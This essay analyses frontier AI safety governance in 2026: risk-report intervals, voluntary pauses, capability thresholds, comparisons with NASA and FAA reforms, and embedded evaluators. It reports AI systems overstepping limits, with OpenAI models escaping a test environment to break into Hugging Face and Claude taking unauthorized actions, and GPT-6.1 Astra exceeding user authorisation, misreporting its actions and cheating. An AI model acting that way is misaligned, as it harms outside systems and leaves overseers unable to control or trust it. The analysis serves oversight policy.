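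Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations after finding that short intervals led to worse tests. Its original policy called for a full round of evaluations every three months. In 2024, staff finished one round three days late, and Anthropic found that the extra time had improved the results. It concluded that the three-month schedule had led teams to test often rather than test comprehensively and improve their methods. It extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power and training efficiency. Version 3.4 of the policy gives no comparable number for "significantly more capable".

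A longer interval does not guarantee a good analysis. METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One of METR's objections was to a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic also issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so the schedule may change again.

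### Launches between reports

The main weakness of periodic review is that an important model can launch just after the date a report covers. The August report covered models as of 15 July, and METR published its two reviews of it on 20 October and 5 November, 97 and 113 days after that cutoff. By then Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. If METR had concluded that the risk was high, its warning would have come nearly four months after the date the report covered. METR had also tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 before their launches, so they did not go unexamined during the review.

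Longer gaps between reports make it more likely that a report will be outdated before the next one appears. Suppose, for illustration, that a company launches a model every 31 days, Anthropic's average in 2026, and that each launch has a 10% chance of making the last report's conclusions seriously out of date. With reports every six months, about six launches fall between reports, so the chance that at least one has this effect is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. With reports every three months, the chance is 27%.

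Now suppose the company keeps the six-month interval but recognises 80% of these models in time and publishes an extra analysis of each. The chance that at least one model gets no analysis before the next report falls to 11%. In this example, recognising important models lowers the risk more than publishing twice as many reports would.

Recognition depends on Anthropic's own judgement, which could miss the combined effect of a series of small updates. A system card's analysis counts as public analysis, so if each card covers the relevant risks, Anthropic may never have to compare the latest model with the one in the last Risk Report. Every model in the series would have had some analysis, but it might never have been as thorough as a Risk Report.

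Faster progress makes a fixed interval between reports riskier. AP (2026), citing METR's assessment, reported that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. At that rate, six months bring as much change as a year did before. To keep the amount of change between reports the same, Anthropic would have to report every three months, but it gave up three-month evaluations in 2024 because they were rushed. It could avoid rushing again by assigning more people to the work, or by using AI for more of the analysis if it can trust the results.

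Periodic review works best for things that affect every model and change fairly slowly, such as a company's security, its monitoring and the way its staff use AI. Examining these thoroughly twice a year is probably better than examining them hurriedly at every launch. New abilities and changes in behaviour come with each new model, so the company still needs to test for them before each release.

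## What makes scrutiny rise again, and does the rise last?

American nuclear regulators tightened their checks after the Three Mile Island accident, and NASA and the FAA tightened theirs after fatal crashes. Before each of these accidents, years of good results had made officials overconfident. OpenAI and Anthropic repeated part of this pattern in 2026, when they slowed some of their work after their models broke into outside computer systems. But several of that year's restrictions followed test results or concern about future models. NASA's experience suggests that even a thorough reform can wear away within 15 years.

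### Restrictions and delays in 2026

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 30 June | US government | Restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak |
| July and August | OpenAI | Paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because tests could not rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity rating |
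| By 29 September | OpenAI | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in two safety tests |
| 29 September | US government and AI companies | Signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced delays to the training, release and internal use of new models |

The June restriction began three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The government barred people who were not US citizens from using either model. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It then built a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts, and the government lifted the restriction after 18 days. All that work concerned a single weakness, which Anthropic called "narrow".

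The jailbreak explains only part of the government's caution. The week before Fable's release, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. On 26 June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to stagger the launch. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

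An accident caused the next change. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). According to OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then decided job by job what could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. This was the first time it had paused development over safety.

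OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it had another reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which had taken no part in the break-in. Its frontier safety policy required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). It launched Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

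Anthropic at first appeared to carry on as normal. In mid-August, it argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts. In the same report, Anthropic cited the recent incidents and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

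About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after the incidents it reported in July. It had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pause in testing made another break-in less likely, but it also reduced outside checking for a time.

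In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). That made both faults more serious, because a person who leaves an agent alone for hours relies on its report to find out what it did.

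### What checking did GPT-6.2 Astra get?

OpenAI launched its next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after news of the cancellation. The best-documented outside check was SecureBio's testing for biological misuse, described in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio got access on 26 October, reported its first findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. That gave it 18 days, compared with eight for GPT-5.5 in April. Only 15 of those days were weekdays, fewer than the 20 working days in the European code of practice, and SecureBio had the updated versions for just one week.

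The testing led OpenAI to change the model. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate classifiers that block them. SecureBio tested an early version with the classifiers switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. GPT-6 Astra had not had this weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with all the normal safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection. If the testing had ended on 30 October, SecureBio would have found the weakness but could not have confirmed the fix.

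OpenAI also ran its own tests, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and internal use of the model. The UK institute tested the model on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out two weeks after the launch, and the abstract does not give the dates of the tests, so they may not have been part of the pre-release checks.

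SecureBio's biological tests cannot show whether OpenAI had fixed the two faults that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The system card has a section called "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI tested for at least one kind of deception. But when OpenAI cancelled Astra, Fazl Barez of Oxford University warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests it failed "does not necessarily address the underlying issue". He wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests.

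The cancellation did not slow OpenAI's releases much. Customers who would have had a new flagship in October got one in mid-November, two to seven weeks later. GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, slightly longer than OpenAI's recent average gap of about two months. In between, the company launched cheaper models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

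On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). News reports emphasised different ones. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) led with the training delay, and Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) led with the pause in releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) combined the two into a six-week delay of one model's release, although the passages it quoted from Amodei describe separate decisions.

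| Measure | What it holds back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers |
| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model by Anthropic's staff | While Anthropic kept testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
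| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment |

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, so the six-week delay adds no testing time for a model that already exists. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. The release pause affects the public most directly. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, which screen for harmful requests, did not meet the standard it thought more capable models needed.

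The limit on internal use deals with harm that can happen before launch. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the 14-day wait as a first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. METR had about two weeks with several models in 2025 and 2026, but the wait adds scrutiny only if someone uses it for testing.

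### Do accidents explain the extra caution?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the pretraining delay. If he is right, accidents do not explain every rise in scrutiny. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before it disclosed the July incidents. OpenAI slowed one model and cancelled another because of test results, before either had harmed the public.

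The accidents may still have changed how companies responded to bad results. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the cheating METR found. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. This comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable and its faults may have been worse.

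In the last row of the illustrative testing-time example, a company that saw a 2% chance of a serious flaw tested for 1.4 weeks. If an accident raises its estimate to 10% and nothing else changes, the best testing time under the formula rises to 4.6 weeks.

The best time also rises if the company loses less by waiting. If that loss halves while the company's estimate stays at 2%, the best time rises from 1.4 to 2.8 weeks. This could have happened to Anthropic. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that OpenAI had also had to slow down that autumn, and suggested that Anthropic was less worried about Chinese competitors than before. If so, Anthropic's caution could fade when a rival speeds up, even if nobody at the company becomes complacent.

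Anthropic also had political reasons to announce a delay. Amodei's essay proposed new AI laws and appeared shortly after an election in which many voters had turned against AI. It also came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion. These motives do not show that the delay was a pretence, because a company can benefit from publicising a delay it believes is necessary.

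### What lasted after Challenger

NASA did not fly the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger. It redesigned the booster joints and created a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency. The shuttle then completed 87 flights without losing a crew. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing.

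The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) concluded that several practices behind the Challenger accident had returned, including schedule pressure and too little concern about equipment that did not perform as expected. Foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. The tank's design allowed no foam loss, but managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. A large piece had come off the same part of the tank three months earlier, and NASA had kept flying. During Columbia's mission, engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers did not try to get them. The board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, much as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986.

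The new safety office had survived, but the board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and could not do detailed analyses of their own. The programme's workforce of civil servants and contractors also fell by 42%, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. These figures cover all shuttle workers, so they do not show how much of the cut fell on safety. But in 1995 a review team led by Christopher Kraft, a former NASA flight director, had called the shuttle mature and reliable and advised NASA to cut back its safety and quality work without reducing safety.

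The redesigned joints never caused another accident. NASA had built that repair into the hardware, where a later manager could not easily remove it to save money. Safety staff and inspections were easier to cut because they cost money every year. OpenAI's new monitoring is a similar recurring expense. It adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, so a manager could save a good deal by reducing it after a few years without incident.

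Even someone who learns correctly from experience will relax after a long enough quiet period. Suppose a company has had 40 clean launches and estimates the accident risk at 2% per launch, as in the earlier Bayesian example. An accident raises the estimate to 3.9%, and 49 further clean launches bring it back to 2%. At Anthropic's 2026 rate of nine launches in eight months, that would take about three and a half years. It would have taken much longer for the shuttle, because NASA averaged about six flights a year between the two accidents. Frequent AI releases could therefore make the effect of an accident wear off sooner.

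### What lasted after the 737 MAX crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second MAX crash. The law required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS that move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's input. It also required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on the agency's behalf at companies such as Boeing, and it banned managers from interfering with those employees' work. After a two-year grace period, the FAA could no longer certify a new airliner without a modern crew alerting system, which the MAX lacked.

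Boeing did not get its two remaining MAX models certified in time. In December 2022, Congress exempted them from the alerting requirement. It relaxed one of the law's clearest rules as soon as that rule would have delayed a product, but in return it required Boeing to add other safety features to the whole MAX family, including aircraft already in service.

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX 9. Nobody died. The FAA limited Boeing's production and sent more inspectors to its factories. That June, the agency's head, Mike Whitaker, told the Senate that its approach before the accident had been too hands-off. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, much less than the price of one airliner. Among other violations, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to approve an aircraft that did not meet the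 standards, so that the company could deliver it on schedule. Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its own aircraft.

The law was meant partly to end the pressure on Boeing's representatives, but the pressure continued. The FAA could still inspect the factories, limit production and propose a fine without Boeing's agreement. No American regulator has comparable powers over an AI company's tests.

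### Can voluntary pauses last?

Sceptics argue that a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that AI needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent accidents. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long the caution lasts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment.

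The companies have already changed some of their promises. Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review on LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. OpenAI was rewriting its policy in August, while that policy was slowing Astra.

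Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a pause is real. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that if such a public claim were false, someone inside the company would probably speak out. An embedded evaluator with access to training schedules could give a firmer answer.

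Amodei replies to the sceptics that good practices spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He considers six weeks a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the recruitment effect "a cool dynamic", but argued that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI and that even Anthropic's own standards are far too low.

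OpenAI and Anthropic agree with the sceptics that voluntary action is not enough. Both endorsed an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Amodei wants legislation, but he rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

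The White House Accord makes the voluntary promises more specific. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Outsiders can check whether the companies meet that deadline, but the commitments remain voluntary. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work before they have an agreed minimum to audit against.

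## Can capability thresholds make scrutiny grow with the stakes?

AI companies use capability thresholds to tie extra checking to what a model can do, whether or not anything has recently gone wrong. One threshold worked much as intended in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because the company could not rule out a "Critical" rating. But OpenAI ran the tests, interpreted the results and wrote the safeguards that let the work resume. Thresholds can make scrutiny rise with the stakes, but current ones leave most decisions to the companies whose models they cover.

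### How a threshold rule works

Under a threshold rule, a company promises that if tests show its model can do a certain dangerous thing, it will take certain steps before continuing. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help people with only basic training create known threats. OpenAI must then protect the model against misuse before releasing it. A model can reach the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development.

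Such a promise helps because the company makes it before it has a finished product to sell. Managers who decide how long to test each product as its launch approaches will weigh each week's delay, but a fixed rule keeps the delay out of the decision as long as they follow it.

Tests are inexact and happen only now and then, so the rule needs a safety margin. Suppose the danger begins at a score of *T*, tests underestimate a model by up to *u* points, models improve by *g* points a month, and the company tests every *m* months. To be safe, it should act when the measured score reaches:

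*T* − (*u* + *g* × *m*)

With a danger level of 100 points, a test error of 3 points, progress of 1 point a month and tests every six months, the company should act at a score of 91. If hurried testing doubles the error, it should act at 88. If the rate of progress doubles instead, it should act at 85.

Anthropic's first policy had such a margin, a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold. The company dropped the fixed number in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its current policy, the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how much models would improve.

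### What six sets of rules require

The table compares three company policies with three public rules. The row for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027.

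| Rules | What triggers a review | What review follows | Who decides | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A significantly more capable model, or the date of the next Risk Report | An analysis of the risks, including whether models have crossed any of four thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No automatic halt; Anthropic promises delays only in certain competitive situations |
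| OpenAI, version 2 | Any frontier model, and other releases that might reach a new threshold | Automated tests, then deeper study if an internal safety group wants it | OpenAI's leadership, on that group's advice | High: no release without sufficient safeguards. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Signs that a model has reached a "critical capability level" | A safety case, meaning a written argument that the risk is acceptable | Google's own governance bodies | No general release until they accept the safety case |
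| EU Code of Practice | A new model that could pose risks across society | A full risk assessment, usually with outside evaluators and at least 20 business days for most tests | The company, supervised by the EU's AI Office | The company must reduce the risk before going ahead; the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially changed frontier model | The assessment in the company's own published framework, with a public summary | The company | No ban on release; fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law |
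| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | The company | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Under the three company policies, no outsider can stop a launch. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership can reject them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision together. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are also dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some directors, must also approve.

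The EU Code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model may score at most negligibly higher on relevant quick tests and must not create new kinds of danger. The reference model must have been fully assessed or have been on the market before the Code appeared. This requirement prevents the long chains of comparison that American medical-device rules allow. The 20-day standard has been less effective so far, since most published testing windows have been shorter.

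SB 53 gives company policies some legal force. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. But the company still chooses what the framework contains. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

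### Hurried tests can miss the threshold

If a company has too little time to measure a model's abilities, it can't find out whether the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic ran into this problem with biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

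A developer that underestimates a dangerous model can also fail to monitor it. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Companies can reduce this danger by acting as if a model has crossed the threshold when they are unsure. OpenAI did so with Astra, days after its tests pointed to a large advance in hacking ability. Anthropic has also introduced safeguards when it was unsure whether a model needed them. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude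 Opus 4.5, a condition that is much easier to judge.

If tests can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in any leading model, the company has to protect all of them as though they had those capabilities. This is practical when the safeguards are inexpensive, and Anthropic says the cost of its protections against biological misuse was reasonable. It is much harder when the next level requires security that can keep out a foreign intelligence service.

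A correct rating also doesn't settle how good the safeguards must be. OpenAI's policy requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, objected that this was not much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. A company under pressure to launch can rate a model honestly and still accept inadequate safeguards.

### Companies can rewrite a threshold as they approach it

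Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It then split its policy into plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic gave three reasons: its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the later requirements. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest level of security for a model's weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. Admitting the problem was better,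 but Anthropic still removed its firmest promise before the most demanding safeguards came due.

Other revisions also came close to when the requirements would take effect. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its "ASL-3" safeguards, it stopped requiring its security under that standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the change would not affect the relevant risks much.

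In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research. It counts the threshold as crossed if a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress and further acceleration seems likely. The revision made clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

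METR later found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. This does not prove that the company has crossed this threshold, because the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. But the details of the definition now matter, because once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must let outsiders review any Risk Report that covers the model and has significant redactions.

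OpenAI also changed its rules late. Its 2025 policy did not specify safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI expected to update the policy before it had such a model. It announced a rewrite only after warning that Astra might be Critical, and it described the new safeguards two days before the launch, when it confirmed the rating.

Some revision is necessary, as most of OpenAI's policy dated from December 2023, before its models could work for hours as agents. Revisions can also make a policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. A company could remain free to revise its policy, but limit the temptation to loosen a rule for a model already in development, by applying loosened rules only to models it has not yet begun to train.

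A policy also needs people to carry it out. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### What happens when a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's policy allows it to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

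The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can do the same things with another. That holds only if the other model is about as useful to them. The requirement to remain more protective than the competitor is weak by itself. If the competitor's safeguards stop half of all attacks, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 90% to stopping 51% and still meet it. So the limit on how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards depends almost entirely on its own judgement of the overall risk.

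Anthropic's policy promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic must match their safety.

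Neither promise covers a close race against companies whose safety is doubtful, which is when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. Anthropic replies that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company also remains free to delay a model when no rule requires a delay, as it did in November.

### The same rule for very different dangers

A threshold triggers stronger safeguards once, but the stakes can keep growing afterwards. Suppose a company releases five High models in a row, each able to do twice as much harm as the one before. The fifth could do 16 times as much harm as the first, but both fall under the same rule because neither has reached Critical. The stakes can also grow without any new ability, as more people use a model or depend on it.

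The current policies partly allow for this. OpenAI's policy requires it to reduce risk "sufficiently", which should mean doing more for a more dangerous model, although the company decides how much more. OpenAI also has to reassess a model if it changes the conditions of use enough to invalidate the old assessment, for example by letting people download the model. One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how heavily people rely on AI systems and what those systems can access, as well as on the systems' abilities.

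The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August adjusts better to growth because it increases with the amount of training. It covers all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, checks every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. But it is meant to catch bad behaviour during development, so it cannot replace tests of what the public could do with the model.

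### A rule that adds up small steps

OpenAI's policy covers incremental updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A company has to test an update to know whether it qualifies, and a series of small updates can still add up to a large change.

An illustrative rule could avoid this by measuring from the last full review. It requires a review of at least 20 business days when any of these things happens:

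- A new model scores at least 5 points above the last fully reviewed one on a general index of ability.
- Six months have passed since the last full review.
- The company gives a model new powers to act, such as spending money or controlling other agents.

Suppose the last fully reviewed model scored 150 and the company releases four more within six months, without giving any of them new powers.

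| Release | Gain | Score | Points above last full review | This rule | A rule that judges each step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | 152 | 2 | Light check | Light check |
| Second | +2 | 154 | 4 | Light check | Light check |
| Third | +2 | 156 | 6 | Full review | Light check |
| Fourth | +6 | 162 | 6 | Full review | Full review |

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one such index. In September 2026 it found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. A company that kept pace with this trend would gain 5 points about every four months and need nearly three full reviews a year. If it launched a model every 31 days, Anthropic's average in 2026, about one launch in four would get a full review. The six-month limit would matter only if the company's score rose by less than 10 points a year.

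If progress doubled to 28 points a year, a review would be due about every nine weeks, and each would take at least four weeks. The company would have to launch less often or start reviewing models earlier in their development.

The rule has weaknesses. A general index can miss a sudden improvement in one dangerous skill, so the company would need similar triggers for biology and hacking. Scores are also uncertain. If a measured gain could be off by 2 points, a true gain of 6 might look like 4, so the company would have to set the trigger at 3 points to be safe. At the current trend, it would then need a review about every two and a half months. A company might also limit a release to a gain of 4.9 points to avoid a review, but this would only delay the review until the next release.

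Delay would be the main cost. If each week of delay costs $50 million, as in the earlier testing-time example, three four-week reviews a year would cost a company up to $600 million. The cost would be lower if the company could do part of the review while finishing the model, or if its competitors followed the same rule.

Evaluators would also need more staff. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took 27.5 person-weeks, or about seven people for four weeks. If five companies each needed 2.8 such reviews a year, the 14 reviews would take a seven-person team 56 weeks, which is more than a year, and two or more would often fall due at once.

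The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, the American government's testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a company could launch its model if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore approve models by default. A stricter law could forbid the launch until the review is finished, but the agency's delays would then hold up the company, so the law would also have to fund enough reviewers.

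### Giving evaluators more access to more capable models

An embedded evaluator can learn how a company works over time, rather than in the few weeks before each launch. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that such evaluators verify whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished product. They could also check the quality of the tests behind a threshold decision.

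On 16 November, OpenAI followed Anthropic in bringing in embedded evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. The rules cover secure on-site work, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. They also include cooling-off periods, which can discourage evaluators from going easy on a company they hope to join.

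Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. American regulators had such supervisors in the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, so working on site does not guarantee good oversight. Evaluators, who lack the legal authority of bank supervisors, may come to share the views of the people they see every day, or keep quiet so that the company invites them back.

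Access could also rise with capability, because more capable models may be better at recognising tests. An illustrative scale could use OpenAI's existing levels:

| Model's level | Minimum access for outside evaluators |
|---|---|
| Below High | The model's answers and written reasoning, and the company's test results |
| High | Also a version without safeguards, and the ability to train it further |
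| Critical | Also the model's internal workings and training records, with embedded evaluators present from the start of training |

The companies do not follow such a scale now. Apollo got less access to Astra, a Critical model, than METR had to the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

Security is the best argument against this scale, because the scale would give the most people access to the most dangerous models. Anthropic restricted its own staff's access to Risk Reports for this reason. It used to have to share completely unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but since July 2026 it has only had to share them with at least 200 employees. Evaluators can reduce the danger by working on site, where they can study a model on the company's computers without taking a copy away.

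### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Greater access does not help much if a company can replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed a remedy in June 2026 that would require each company to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. The proposal also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents this as going further than California and New York law, which already require safety frameworks and system cards.

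An evaluator that a company hires normally wants the company to hire it again. A public body could end this dependence by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fee collected from every developer. The banker whom Eric Kolchinsky of Moody's turned down could take his deal to another rating agency, but a developer under this system could not choose another evaluator.

The cost would be small for companies of this size. Two seven-person teams would cost $14 million a year, assuming $1 million per person for pay, equipment and computing power. Finding 14 qualified people who did not already work for an AI company would probably be harder than funding them.

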